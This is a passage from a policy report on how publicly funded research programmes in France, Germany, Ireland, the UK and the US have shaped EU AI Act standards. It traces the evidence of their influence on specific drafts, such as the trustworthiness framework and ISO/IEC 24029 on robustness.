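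Even a large national programme can supply only some of the people who work on AI standards. JTC 21 has about 200 experts from some 25 countries, and more than 1,000 people work on AI standards at national level, according to Hallensleben's *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond* (2026). *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (2024), by Hilding and Fischer, two consultants at the Danish standards body, lists eight people who led the committee or its working groups in May 2024. Sebastian Hallensleben of Germany chaired the committee, and Patrick Bezombes of France was vice-chair and helped lead a working group. The other six came from France, Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg and the UK.

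### France: a research programme and a mandate for AFNOR

The French government set up a "Grand Challenge" to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. It had separate parts for research, standards and the evaluation of applications (Morvan, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, 2024). A new programme called Confiance.ai did the research, and AFNOR, the national standards body, handled the standards work.

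Confiance.ai had a four-year budget of €45 million, according to the trade publication ActuIA. The state and large companies shared the cost. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists 13 founding members: nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research organisations, including Inria and the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission. AFNOR was not among them. Nearly 50 partners eventually took part.

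The partners tested their methods on the companies' own products. Renault, for example, had an AI system that checked the welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to rely on it, especially for critical welds. The programme evaluated how robust the system was, how well people could explain its results, and ways to monitor it in use. By the end, Confiance.ai had produced more than 130 guidelines, 50 software tools and a method for the whole engineering process.

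Confiance.ai's influence on standards is harder to establish. IRT SystemX, the institute that led the programme, calls it an "active participant in recommendation of norms" on the risks in the AI Act. The abstract of Morvan's white paper similarly says that the programme contributed "in support of standards". Neither source names a standard that changed as a result. The partners also hoped that their tools would become a "global de facto standard", meaning one established by companies' use rather than a committee's approval.

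Some links to formal standards bodies are more specific. The CEA has taken part in ISO and CEN-CENELEC committees, and in Adra-e, an EU project that monitors AI standards and recommends new ones, according to *No Trust without regulation!* (2023). ActuIA reported that Confiance.ai also signed a partnership with EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards. The partnership suited a programme whose founders included Airbus, Safran and Thales, but EUROCAE does not write the AI Act standards.

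Confiance.ai's research ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA. Most of JTC 21's drafts went to public enquiry between November 2025 and May 2026, by Hallensleben's timeline, so the programme had the same timing problem as many Horizon projects. But its companies had a reason to continue. Six of the founding members, five of them companies, led a one-year follow-up with state support. In September 2025 this became a permanent organisation in Brussels, the European Trustworthy AI Association.

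The European Trustworthy AI Association has more than 30 members, including research laboratories in eight countries. One of its working groups organises contributions to standards, notably those of ISO and CEN-CENELEC, according to the association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The association could therefore defend a proposal for years after the original grant ended. But it started late, and by 2026 the standards working groups had already made many of the main choices in the AI Act drafts.

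The French government committed far less money to AFNOR's AI standards work, €1.2 million according to ActuIA. ATEE (2025), a French energy association, reports that the government gave AFNOR the mandate in May 2021. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 the following month, so French experts had support from the start.

The aims were openly national. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024), a report by an AI industry association, lists among them a greater "capacity for influence" to promote the standards that France wanted. AFNOR consulted 260 French organisations in the summer of 2021 and published a roadmap with six priorities:

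- trust, including security, robustness, transparency and fairness
- governance and risk management
- human oversight and incident reporting
- the skills of certification bodies
- simulation and other digital tools
- easier access to standards

Several of these match subjects on which the Commission later requested standards. That is weak evidence of French influence, because the Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it was clear from the proposal that standards on risk and oversight would be needed. The roadmap also wrongly treated ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible harmonised standard, and the Commission later rejected it.

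Hub France IA gives two more specific examples: French-led European work on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and on a catalogue of risks. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2023) confirms that JTC 21 had projects on both subjects but does not name the country that proposed them.

Bezombes chaired the French committee and has held posts in JTC 21. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on the draft transparency standard prEN 18229-2, lists Bezombes as a convenor and a StandICT.eu fellow. French and EU public money therefore supported overlapping work, and outsiders cannot tell which funding was responsible for the results.

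AFNOR had more trouble recruiting newcomers. It ran a 16-month awareness project with Hub France IA from October 2022. Nine online sessions drew 251 attendances in total, and the smallest had ten people. Hub France IA concluded that organisations using AI had no real knowledge of the standards, and that small suppliers worried about the cost of buying and applying them. The sessions may have brought a few companies into the French committee, but the project report gives no number.

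AFNOR's clearest result may be its general reference document on "frugal AI", which uses less energy and fewer resources. In November 2025, France's national auditor reported that the document was about to become an international standard (Cour des comptes, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*). Energy use is not among the ten subjects of the Commission's request, so there was probably less competition over the text.

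### Germany: standards bodies inside the research projects

Germany began with testing. Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute, announced that it had signed an agreement in 2020 with the Federal Office for Information Security to develop test methods that could serve as a basis for standards. Their first large project, Certified AI, started in early 2021 with money from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

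DIN, the German standards body, was a full partner in the Certified AI project. DIN's *Certified AI* also lists RWTH Aachen University, the Federal Office for Information Security (an associated partner) and about 25 other associated organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance and chemicals. With DIN as a partner, researchers don't have to spend much of the grant finding out which committee to approach, a problem that MobiSpaces and KINAITICS had in the EU programmes.

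Fraunhofer IAIS has also used DIN's faster procedure, in which a temporary consortium writes a document called a DIN SPEC, much like a CWA. Maximilian Poretschkin, a researcher at the institute, initiated one, and the plan for it was accepted in April 2024, according to DIN (2024).

DIN and its electrical counterpart, DKE, have also published two editions of a national roadmap for AI standards with government backing. In the second, they recommend a "horizontal" quality standard that would apply to AI in every industry and provide a basis for more specific tests and certificates (DIN). They wanted criteria that describe an AI system technically and make its quality measurable, whereas EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality. The roadmap did not lead to the single standard it recommended, though the drafts on accuracy, datasets or cybersecurity may still include the idea.

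Several research projects put parts of the roadmap into practice. The rail project safe.trAIn, the first official "lighthouse project", obtained guest access to the joint AI committee of DIN and DKE, so its researchers could follow new standards and pass on their own results. In March 2025 it produced DIN DKE SPEC 99002, a set of terms for AI in railways, according to DIN's *safe.trAIn*.

In another project, which ran from January 2022 to June 2024, DIN and a Fraunhofer alliance developed a way to check whether existing standards still work for products that contain AI. They also planned a prototype AI tool to help review 30,000 standards (DIN). If a machinery standard assumes that a machine always behaves in the same way, for instance, a committee may need to revise it before a manufacturer can add a learning system. The federal economics ministry funded the project as part of the government's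 AI strategy.

The same ministry funds UncertAInty, a 30-month project on how to describe and measure the uncertainty in an AI system's results. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, its partners from industry, research and standardisation work directly on an international document, ISO/IEC TS 25223. Starting with a named document makes a contribution much more likely and easier to check. However, the document is a technical specification, so it cannot become a harmonised standard in that form.

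MISSION KI is much larger, with €32 million from the federal digital ministry according to MISSION KI (2025), or €32.5 million according to acatech's *MISSION KI*. Acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, runs the initiative. Only part of the money went to standards, because the initiative also covers work on the data economy.

MISSION KI's main product in this area is a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI, with an online testing portal. VDE, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS developed the standard, according to VDE's *MISSION KI*. The programme expects start-ups to use the standard as evidence of quality when they bid for contracts, and public buyers to use it to compare products.

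Harmonised standards under the AI Act mainly concern high-risk systems, so the MISSION KI standard complements JTC 21's work. It gives no presumption of conformity, but it could still influence companies if enough public buyers ask for it. Several of its developers sell audits or tests, so they have useful experience but also a commercial interest in customers expecting an assessment.

The initiative has tried to connect this work with formal standards. In November 2024 it held a workshop on automated AI testing with DKE and Fraunhofer IAIS, according to DKE's *Skalierbare KI-Prüfung mit SMART Standards* (2024). The plan was to define requirements in standards and automatically measure the corresponding properties of models and data. This approach would suit accuracy requirements better than requirements for meaningful human oversight, which depends on people and working conditions as well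 as software.

Germany also helps JTC 21 less visibly. In 2025, when DIN reported major difficulties in reaching consensus on the AI Act standards, its staff supported JTC 21's working groups on individual projects. Staff who organise comments and meetings don't decide the wording, but a committee that is behind schedule needs their help. None of this proves that German research won Germany the chair, since a country with its industrial weight could expect a leading post anyway.

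### Ireland and the United Kingdom: research institutes

ADAPT is an Irish research centre for digital technology, with researchers at Dublin City University, Trinity College Dublin and elsewhere. Its best-documented contribution is supporting other people's standards work. Academics at Dublin City University led HSbooster.eu, the EU mentoring service, according to ADAPT's *European Research Project, HSBooster, Concludes with a Strong Legacy* (2025).

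Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues at Trinity argue in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) that large multinational companies supply most participants in standards committees because they can keep teams of experienced experts. Academics, small firms and charities struggle to contribute for long enough. The researchers add that adopting international texts can weaken these groups further, because experts from around the world wrote those texts.

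Ireland's position fits the argument, though it is only one case. None of the eight JTC 21 leaders in May 2024 came from Ireland, so on this evidence ADAPT had no leading post in the committee, even though it had enough expertise to lead a Europe-wide mentoring service. Its researchers can still comment through the Irish standards body, and a good comment can matter more than a leadership post.

Lewis and colleagues also point to a limit on what academics in law and ethics can contribute. ISO and CEN-CENELEC rules discourage standards from dealing directly with legal compliance, so rights and ethics tend to be covered in technical reports, which contain no requirements. Engineers can therefore get a new robustness test into a standard more easily than lawyers can get in a better account of discrimination.

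The UK's AI Standards Hub is a different kind of institution. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, runs it with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. Between them they have researchers, testing experts and a national standards body. BSI kept its membership of CEN and CENELEC after the UK left the EU, so it can still vote on European standards, although British law does not require anyone to follow them.

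Two of the eight JTC 21 leaders in 2024, James Davenport and Ansgar Koene, were from the UK. There is no evidence that they owed their posts to the Hub, and BSI has long experience of European committees.

The Hub's visible contribution is mostly information. *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, a post by Smith on the Hub's website, describes arguments inside CEN-CENELEC over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also built a free website that tracks each draft standard for the AI Act. Before that, people outside the committees had to piece together each draft's progress from fragments of minutes and work programmes. A newcomer who can see which drafts are open is more likely to comment in time, but this kind of help can't be seen in the text of a standard.

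### The United States: a consortium and "zero drafts"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, convened a consortium on AI safety in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium supported the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is unclear how active the consortium remains. NIST's March 2026 webinar, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, had agenda items on the agency's early research and its "zero drafts" but none on the consortium.

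Zero drafts are the more direct attempt to influence standards. NIST announced the pilot project in March 2025 after hearing complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help to write them. These complaints are hard to resolve together, so the project gathers wide comment before a committee starts work. Its leader, Jesse Dunietz, describes it as "explicitly meant to feed into formal standards development" (Dunietz, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*).

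For each topic, NIST first publishes a concept paper and collects comments. Its staff then write a draft, revise it after further rounds of comment and submit it to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard. The normal process applies from there, so committee members can change anything, and NIST expects that they will.

The pilot has two topics. In July 2026, NIST released the first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026). It lists the information that developers should or could publish about a model or dataset. The comment period closed on 16 September. NIST said the next version might be final, and ANSI confirmed in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) that NIST plans to submit the result to a standards body. There is no sign that NIST has done so yet.

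Work on the second topic, how organisations should test and evaluate AI systems, is less advanced. NIST has published a detailed outline and asked for comments (NIST). The planned text will set out concepts and a general approach but no specific test methods, so it would not specify how accurate a system must be. In August 2026 NIST released a separate framework with a four-stage method for designing evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

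The first full draft came 16 months after the announcement. The project may still save time if a committee then agrees quickly, but no zero draft has reached that stage. A text sent to SC 42 would also have to get through JTC 21 before it affected the AI Act.

### How the models compare

The table sets the main programmes side by side.

| Programme | Public money | Main participants | Output | Link to committees |
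|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confiance.ai | Part of €45 million | Nine companies and four research organisations as founders | Engineering method, guidelines and tools | CEA's committee work; successor's working group |
| AFNOR's mandate | €1.2 million | 260 organisations consulted | Roadmap with six priorities | AFNOR votes; French vice-chair in 2024 |
| Certified AI | Not given | Fraunhofer IAIS, DIN, universities and about 25 associates | Test methods | DIN was a partner |
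| MISSION KI | About €32 million, for all its work | Acatech, VDE, Fraunhofer IAIS, auditors and testers | Voluntary standard for low-risk AI | Workshop with DKE |
| ADAPT | Not given | Irish universities | Mentoring and research on standards | No JTC 21 leader in 2024 |
| AI Standards Hub | Not given | Alan Turing Institute, BSI, National Physical Laboratory | Public information | BSI votes |
| Zero drafts | Not given | NIST staff and public commenters | One full draft and one outline | No known submission |

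Confiance.ai shows that an industry-led consortium can test its ideas on real products and that its members have commercial reasons to stay involved after the grant ends. But its founders, which included no consumer group or trade union, chose problems from their own factories, aircraft and ships. A method for checking welds may help with robustness in general, but it is of little use for software that ranks job applicants.

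Public institutes have a smaller commercial stake and can keep staff beyond a single project. But they depend on others for access to standards work, so it matters that DIN joined Certified AI and that BSI helps run the UK's AI Standards Hub. ADAPT had no such arrangement in HSbooster.eu, where it mainly advised other projects.

Government drafting makes influence easier to measure. NIST publishes the comments it receives, so anyone will be able to compare them with the zero draft, and the zero draft with any standard that follows. Neither Confiance.ai nor MISSION KI offers a comparable way to trace its influence on JTC 21. However, NIST gives up control of the text when it submits it, and a committee could rewrite or reject it.

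Research spending also seems to be a poor predictor of influence on standards. AFNOR's €1.2 million was less than 3% of Confiance.ai's budget, yet it paid for work inside the system that appoints experts and votes. France might have won its posts in JTC 21 without that money. Still, a government that mainly wants to change the wording of a standard would probably have more influence by paying more people to attend the meetings than by funding another set of tools.

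## Which AI standards can be traced to funded research?

Public money has paid for people to work on several of the main AI Act standards, but outsiders can rarely trace a passage in these standards to a research project. The clearest link dates from 2017, before the AI committees existed, and involves a text that is not a formal standard.

The evidence comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest:

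- participation: someone paid with public research money helped to write the standard
- citation: a funded project submitted a document to the committee, or the committee cited one
- content: a definition, method or passage from funded work appears in the final text

Matching content is better evidence that a research project influenced a standard than an expert's seat in the working group or a citation in the bibliography. An expert can attend for three years without changing a clause, and drafters can cite a paper they barely used. Matching content can also mislead, because a project and a committee may both have borrowed a phrase from the AI Act without either influencing the other.

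| Case | Strongest evidence | Where the trail stops |
|---|---|---|
| SATORI and CWA 17145 | Content | At a workshop agreement |
| Trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229 | Participation | At the names of funded project leaders |
| Dataset quality | Content in a technical report | Between that report and the draft standard, prEN 18284 |
| Bias, prEN 18283 | Participation | At one funded convenor |
| Robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029 | Participation, for Part 3 | At a foreword that names only the committee |

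### SATORI and CWA 17145

SATORI was a 45-month EU project on how institutions assess the ethics of research and innovation. It had 17 partners from 13 countries and began with an inventory of existing practices, according to CORDIS. It led to a two-part CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA). Part 1, CEN's *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), covers who should sit on an ethics committee and how it should work. Part 2 covers how to assess the ethical impact of a project.

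According to the introduction to Part 1, the European Commission funded SATORI, and the project's "research findings are the basis of this CWA". The definitions support this. The definition of "ethics assessment" comes from a 2015 SATORI report that compared practices in the EU and other countries. The workshop adapted its definitions of "ethics committee" and "innovation" from the same report, and part of its definition of "beneficence" from a later one. The bibliography lists both reports, so anyone can compare the wording.

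The workshop also drew on sources outside the project. It took its definition of personal data from EU law and adapted its definition of justice from the philosopher John Rawls. The sources appear beside the definitions, so readers can tell which parts came from elsewhere.

It is harder to tell whether people outside SATORI shaped the text. The foreword lists the kinds of organisation that supported the text, such as universities and industry, but not their names, which readers must request from CEN. It also dates the public call for participants to August 2017, four months after the workshop agreed the text. The date is presumably a typing error, but it leaves the public record unclear about when outsiders could join.

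The agreement "can in no way be held as being an official standard", according to CEN's cover page. The Danish Board of Technology used the more hopeful term "pre-standard" in its press release, *First international ethics assessment pre-standard for Research & Innovation*. CEN confirmed Part 1 in June 2023, so it was still current six years after publication, but there is no sign that it became a European standard. The agreement is written for ethics committees rather than companies selling AI systems, although one annex has a section on computer science.

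SATORI had advantages that AI projects now lack. It chose its own subject, the workshop was named after it, and the people who attended approved the result. A project that brings a text to JTC 21 faces competing drafts, a law that the text must match, and votes by national bodies that have no obligation to support it.

### The trustworthiness framework

The trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, is JTC 21's broadest draft for the AI Act. It covers five of the ten subjects in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 originally put accuracy and robustness together, but now gives each its own part. Robustness had no text under its own title in July, but DIN registered that part as a project on 4 August 2026.

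The evidence of participation is strong. StandICT.eu's profile of Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, one of its fellows, lists five funded proposals, all on the framework. A biography from OpenWebSearch.eu describes Bisconti as the standard's project leader and a former ethics manager for several Horizon projects. Bisconti therefore brought experience of EU research to the standard, as well as EU funding.

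Luca Nannini, another fellow, leads the parts on transparency, accuracy and robustness and co-leads the one on human oversight, according to StandICT.eu's *Luca Nannini*. EU money has therefore supported the leaders of at least four of the five parts. Project leaders have more influence than most members of a working group because they manage the text that everyone else comments on.

The text itself is much harder to trace to funded research. The foreword to the May 2026 draft of Part 1, on logging, credits JTC 21 and mentions the Commission's request, but names no project, grant or author. The draft relies on three other standards, which cover quality management, risk management and logging. It takes its definitions of "provider" and "deployer" from the AI Act, and its definition of "life cycle" from an international engineering standard.

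Similar wording can easily give the false impression that a standard adopted an academic's idea. In one possible match, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, should record the datasets used and the people who verified a match. The draft standard on logging has sections on the reference database and on the people involved in review.

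But Article 12 of the AI Act already requires both records, which is the simplest explanation for the match. Bisconti had also spent several years on the framework before publishing the paper with Galisai in February 2026, so the committee's work may have influenced the paper.

In StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), another fellow reported contributing to the working draft that JTC 21 sent to national experts on 12 November 2024. The post doesn't identify any clause that came from the fellow's work. To find one, an outsider would have to compare successive drafts, and the committee keeps its working drafts confidential.

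The committee did at least plan to use research. In February 2024, CEN-CENELEC's managers for JTC 21 listed four ways to meet their two-year deadline. The last was to "build on research and open consortial specifications" where these were available, and the first was to adopt or adapt international standards. Under the original proposal, which BSI published, the framework would likewise refer to documents from ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and IEEE (an engineers' association that also writes standards).

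### Dataset quality and bias

The JTC 21 technical report on data, CEN/CLC/TR 18115, draws on the Joint Research Centre's 2022 workshop for more than the title of a section. CEN-CENELEC reproduced two of the workshop report's figures and quoted its passages on the launch of JTC 21 and on the use of international standards in Europe. They also took over a list of problems with medical data:

- legal compliance
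- completeness and correctness
- whether the data are up to date
- consistency within and between datasets
- how well the data represent the relevant people
- balance
- avoidance of bias

JTC 21 then reorganised the list. It treated compliance, completeness, consistency and being up to date as qualities that data can have in any system, and suggested adding accuracy and credibility. It treated representativeness, balance and avoidance of bias as qualities of a dataset as a whole. For example, a hospital's records could all be correct but include too few older patients. This is evidence of influence on content, because the committee took a specific list from publicly funded work, credited it and developed it.

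Most of the technical report, however, has other origins. Its full model of data quality and most of its definitions are based on international standards. A figure reproduced in the workshop report shows that JTC 21 already had a group called "Data governance & quality for AI" before that report came out. The workshop therefore gave useful material to an existing project.

The traceable link to funded research does not extend to the document that matters most for the law, the draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will contain requirements and define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Three of these four properties also appear in the workshop's list.

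That overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the workshop and the draft standard probably share these terms as a result of both following the legislation. Article 10 of the AI Act requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had similar wording, more than a year before the workshop. CEN-CENELEC (2022) presented the workshop as a response to that proposal, which had created a need to turn legal requirements into standards.

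The evidence of a link to funded research is weaker for the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, which covers bias in data and bias from the design of an algorithm. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* lists one fellow involved in the draft, Patrick Bezombes, as a convenor. Bezombes is also listed for the dataset draft, along with James Davenport. No public evidence connects a clause on bias with a research project, and SC 42 had already published a technical report on measuring and treating bias in 2021, which gave the European drafters an obvious starting point.

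### Robustness and formal methods

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is the most technical of these cases. Robustness means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs vary, for instance because a patient lies at a slightly different angle in a scanner. Part 1 is an overview. Part 2 covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware has a certain property. Part 3 covers statistical methods.

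A classifier is locally robust at an input x if no change of at most e to any of the values in x alters its answer. Suppose a bank's classifier gives each loan applicant the score

0.6a − 0.4b + 0.1

where a is income and b is debt, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The bank approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 scores 0.30 − 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.32, and gets the loan.

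If both values can change by up to e, the worst case for the applicant is that income falls by e and debt rises by e. The lower income reduces the score by 0.6e and the higher debt reduces it by 0.4e, so the largest possible drop is e. The score cannot fall below 0.32 − e, so the approval is safe for every e below 0.32.

This short calculation covers every possible combination of changes within the limit, while testing a thousand similar applicants would cover only those thousand. When the property doesn't hold, a formal method can produce a counterexample. With e = 0.4, for instance, income could fall to 0.1 and debt could rise to 0.6. The score would then be 0.06 − 0.24 + 0.10 = −0.08, and the bank would refuse the loan.

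The result applies only near this one applicant. Someone with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores just 0.02, so a change of 0.02 in both values is enough to bring the score down to zero. A robust classifier can also be wrong. For example, one that approves everyone is perfectly robust, but it would approve applicants the bank should reject.

Real neural networks are harder to analyse because they combine thousands or millions of such sums, usually with a step in between that replaces negative numbers with zero. One formal technique, abstract interpretation, passes whole ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. This saves work but can be too cautious. For example, a network that makes two copies of a, subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1 always gives a score of 0.1. But if a can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a method that tracks the two copies separately has to allow for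 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.3, so it can't confirm that the score stays positive.

The draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), sets out a general three-step procedure. The user describes the system mathematically, states the requirement in the same way, and applies a formal method to check whether the system meets it. The check produces a proof or a counterexample, or is inconclusive. According to the draft, formal methods can struggle with large networks, and research on using them for neural networks is still active.

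SC 42 also distinguishes local from global robustness. In its example of a local property, a network that correctly identifies a picture as a car might have to give the same answer when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. Global properties hold for all possible inputs. They are easier to state when each input has a clear meaning, as in systems that stop aircraft from colliding, than when the inputs are pixels.

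None of this determines how large e should be. The draft requires users to define the range of inputs and the stability they expect, but gives no general figure. If the bank scales income so that 1 means €100,000, then e = 0.05 allows for a change of €5,000. With the same classifier, the applicant's approval passes a test at e = 0.05 but fails one at e = 0.4, so a company that chooses its own e has an obvious reason to choose a small one.

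Research can help with this choice by measuring how much camera angles or patients' positions vary in practice. How much protection people should have against rare variations is a judgement about risk. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set thresholds that suit every sector, since an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to supply the methods and sector standards to set the thresholds. JTC 21's managers planned a similar division in 2024. Where no sector standard exists, the company developing the system will probably choose e.

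The origins of the text are mostly hidden. National bodies voted on the draft between July and October 2022, and SC 42 published the final version in August 2023, according to ISO/IEC's page for the standard. The draft's foreword names only the committee. The drafters cite other work when they distinguish local from global robustness, but those citations don't link the standard to a particular grant.

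StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* lists Bezombes as a fellow for Part 3, which is some evidence of participation. A French research contribution to the series is also plausible, because France's atomic energy commission, a founder of Confiance.ai, has taken part in ISO committees, and Confiance.ai studied robustness in industrial AI. However, neither fact links Confiance.ai to a specific clause.

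The method has also been slow to reach European standards. CEN approved Part 1 as a European technical report on 17 December 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 2 was still "in process" in February 2024, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence (AI)* shows only a preliminary review that closed in January 2023. The new robustness part of the trustworthiness framework could give formal methods more legal weight by referring to Part 2, but somebody would still have to choose e.

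### Other links, and the missing failures

A few other documents have visible links to public funding. Alessio Tartaro's funded proposals covered several stages of EN 18274, the standard on the skills of AI ethicists, which makes it a good example of participation. StandICT.eu also funded Tartaro to add fundamental rights and the protection of children to the draft on risk management. That aim is specific enough for readers to look for it in the final standard.

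StandICT.eu also funded a fellowship for Adam Smith of BCS, a British professional body for IT, to work on logging. The European draft on logging now relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith's proposal doesn't mention that standard, so the fellowship shows only that he was funded to work on logging in general.

JTC 21's technical report on data includes about a page on "the MES-CoBraD approach" to AI in healthcare, named after a research project on brain disorders, as one of its examples of best practice. This is an achievement for the project, but the report is informative, so companies don't have to follow its examples.

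Standards bodies can credit grants clearly. CEN-CENELEC's (2020) guide to workshop agreements acknowledges that the document incorporates results funded by Horizon 2020, and gives the project's name, STAIR4SECURITY, and its grant number. A similar line in the foreword of each AI standard would take little effort to add and would answer many of the questions here. It would show only that some content came from a project, but readers can't learn even that from the logging draft.

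Failures are much harder to find, and there is no well-documented case of JTC 21 or SC 42 rejecting a research consortium's proposal. Such cases very probably exist, since committees regularly turn down comments and proposals. But projects have little reason to report a rejection to their funders, and committees don't publish them.

The closest examples of a committee rejecting a project's text are projects that never got as far as a proposal. MobiSpaces was still looking for the right committees almost two years into its grant. Germany's national roadmap recommended a single AI quality standard for all industries, but JTC 21 did not write one. Because neither is a clear case of rejection, the known cases make the route from research to standards look easier than it is.

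### How often do research projects contribute?

The European Commission's main study of this question is its *Scoping study for supporting the development of a code of practice* (2022), which covers projects under Horizon 2020. The work began with a survey of organisations that had received EU research money, in May and June 2021. A longer study followed from June 2021 to March 2022, according to Tardos (2023), a presentation by the Commission official responsible for it. The Commission based its 2023 Code of Practice mainly on the scoping study.

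The researchers found a "stable and recurring set of elements of good practice", according to the abstract on WBC-RTI.info. They also found that exploratory research and formal standardisation differ in nature and are hard to synchronise. Projects that took up standards work generally also had to deal with a wider range of outside organisations. This fits the experience of the AI projects, which often had results too late or didn't know whom to approach.

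The study is less useful for estimating how often projects succeed, because it looks mainly at successes. The European Commission describes it as identifying how researchers "engaged successfully" with standards. This is a sensible way to collect advice, but even if every successful project hired a standards expert early, readers wouldn't know how many unsuccessful ones did the same.

Tardos listed the Code and HSbooster.eu as responses to a problem, the "unexploited potential" of research that prepares the ground for standards. The Commission therefore believed that projects were contributing less than they could. HSbooster.eu's figures don't show whether projects went on to contribute more, because they mostly describe the service's own work. In *Intermediate Standards Impact Report*, for example, Farrell, Mahdi and colleagues count 31 recommendations from 35 reports that the service's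 advisers had reviewed, but a recommendation to contact a committee is several steps away from a clause in a standard.

Measuring how much funded research contributes to AI standards would require a list of all the relevant projects, including those that gave up, and a count of how many joined a committee, how many submitted text and how much of that text stayed in the standards. No such count seems to exist for JTC 21 or SC 42. The public figures on mentored projects and paid fellows cannot replace it, because they leave out projects that received no help and experts who worked without a fellowship.

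### Would the same text have appeared anyway?

Even if every step from a grant to a clause were documented, that would not prove the grant made a difference, because the committee might have written the same clause without it. This is quite likely where the AI Act already specifies the content, as it does for the records that biometric systems must keep. It is also likely where an international standard already exists, because JTC 21's managers wanted to use existing international standards first.

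SATORI probably made the most difference. Without it, the SATORI workshop would not have happened, and CEN had no other obvious reason to write about ethics committees in 2017. Someone else might eventually have produced guidance on the subject, but without definitions from SATORI's reports.

Funding may have affected the speed and quality of work on the AI Act standards more than the ideas in them. In their February 2024 presentation, JTC 21's managers appealed for "people who can write (!)" and "people who can build consensus (!!)" to serve as editors and convenors. In *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, StandICT.eu publicly asked experts in those two subjects to join the working groups. When a committee is this short of people, paying one good editor could get a draft finished months earlier.

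The funding may also have had more effect because JTC 21 chose to write some standards without ISO/IEC. According to ETUC, it declined joint development on two subjects, trustworthiness and risk management, citing the "specificities of the European context". European drafters then had to write more of the text themselves, which left project leaders such as Bisconti and Nannini with more choices, some of which experts from outside Europe would have made under joint development.

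However, many fellows would probably have taken part without the funding. A consultant who advises companies on the AI Act has a commercial reason to know the standards early, and a university may already pay a researcher to attend. A fellowship of up to €10,000 might allow an expert who would otherwise comment occasionally to do serious editing, or it might only cover costs that the expert or an employer would have paid.

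StandICT.eu could test whether its fellowships affect who writes the standards by comparing applicants who scored just above the funding threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups were probably similar in experience and proposal quality. If those who narrowly missed out later edited drafts and submitted comments almost as often as those who narrowly won, the fellowships made little difference.

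## Whose idea of safety do the standards contain?

The idea of safety in the AI Act's standards comes mainly from EU product law, where risk means harm to people. JTC 21 has added fundamental rights to that idea. It has borrowed much of its vocabulary from management standards, which treat risk as a matter of an organisation's own goals. The ideas that have survived from AI ethics are mostly ones that a company could test or keep records of. Few ideas have come from AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

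### Five traditions

| Tradition | What counts as a risk | Home | Texts that carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management systems | The effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives | ISO | ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Product safety | The probability and severity of harm to people | EU product law and joint ISO/IEC guides | prEN 18228 |
| Functional safety | Harm that follows when a safety-related control system fails | IEC, and ISO for road vehicles | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
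| Ethics | Harm to people or society, including harm that is hard to measure | The Commission's expert group of 2018 and 2019 | ISO/IEC TR 24368, EN 18274 |
| Fundamental rights | Unjustified interference with a person's legal rights | The EU Charter, courts and equality bodies | Annexes to prEN 18228 and EN 18286 |

In management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, and that effect can be good or bad. A late product launch is a risk, and so is a market that turns out bigger than expected. Harm to customers matters if the organisation has made avoiding it a goal, or if it leads to lawsuits or lost sales.

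Product safety starts from the person who may get hurt. A toy maker must deal with a part that a child could choke on, even if the accident would not cost the company money. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act uses this model rather than that of earlier EU digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

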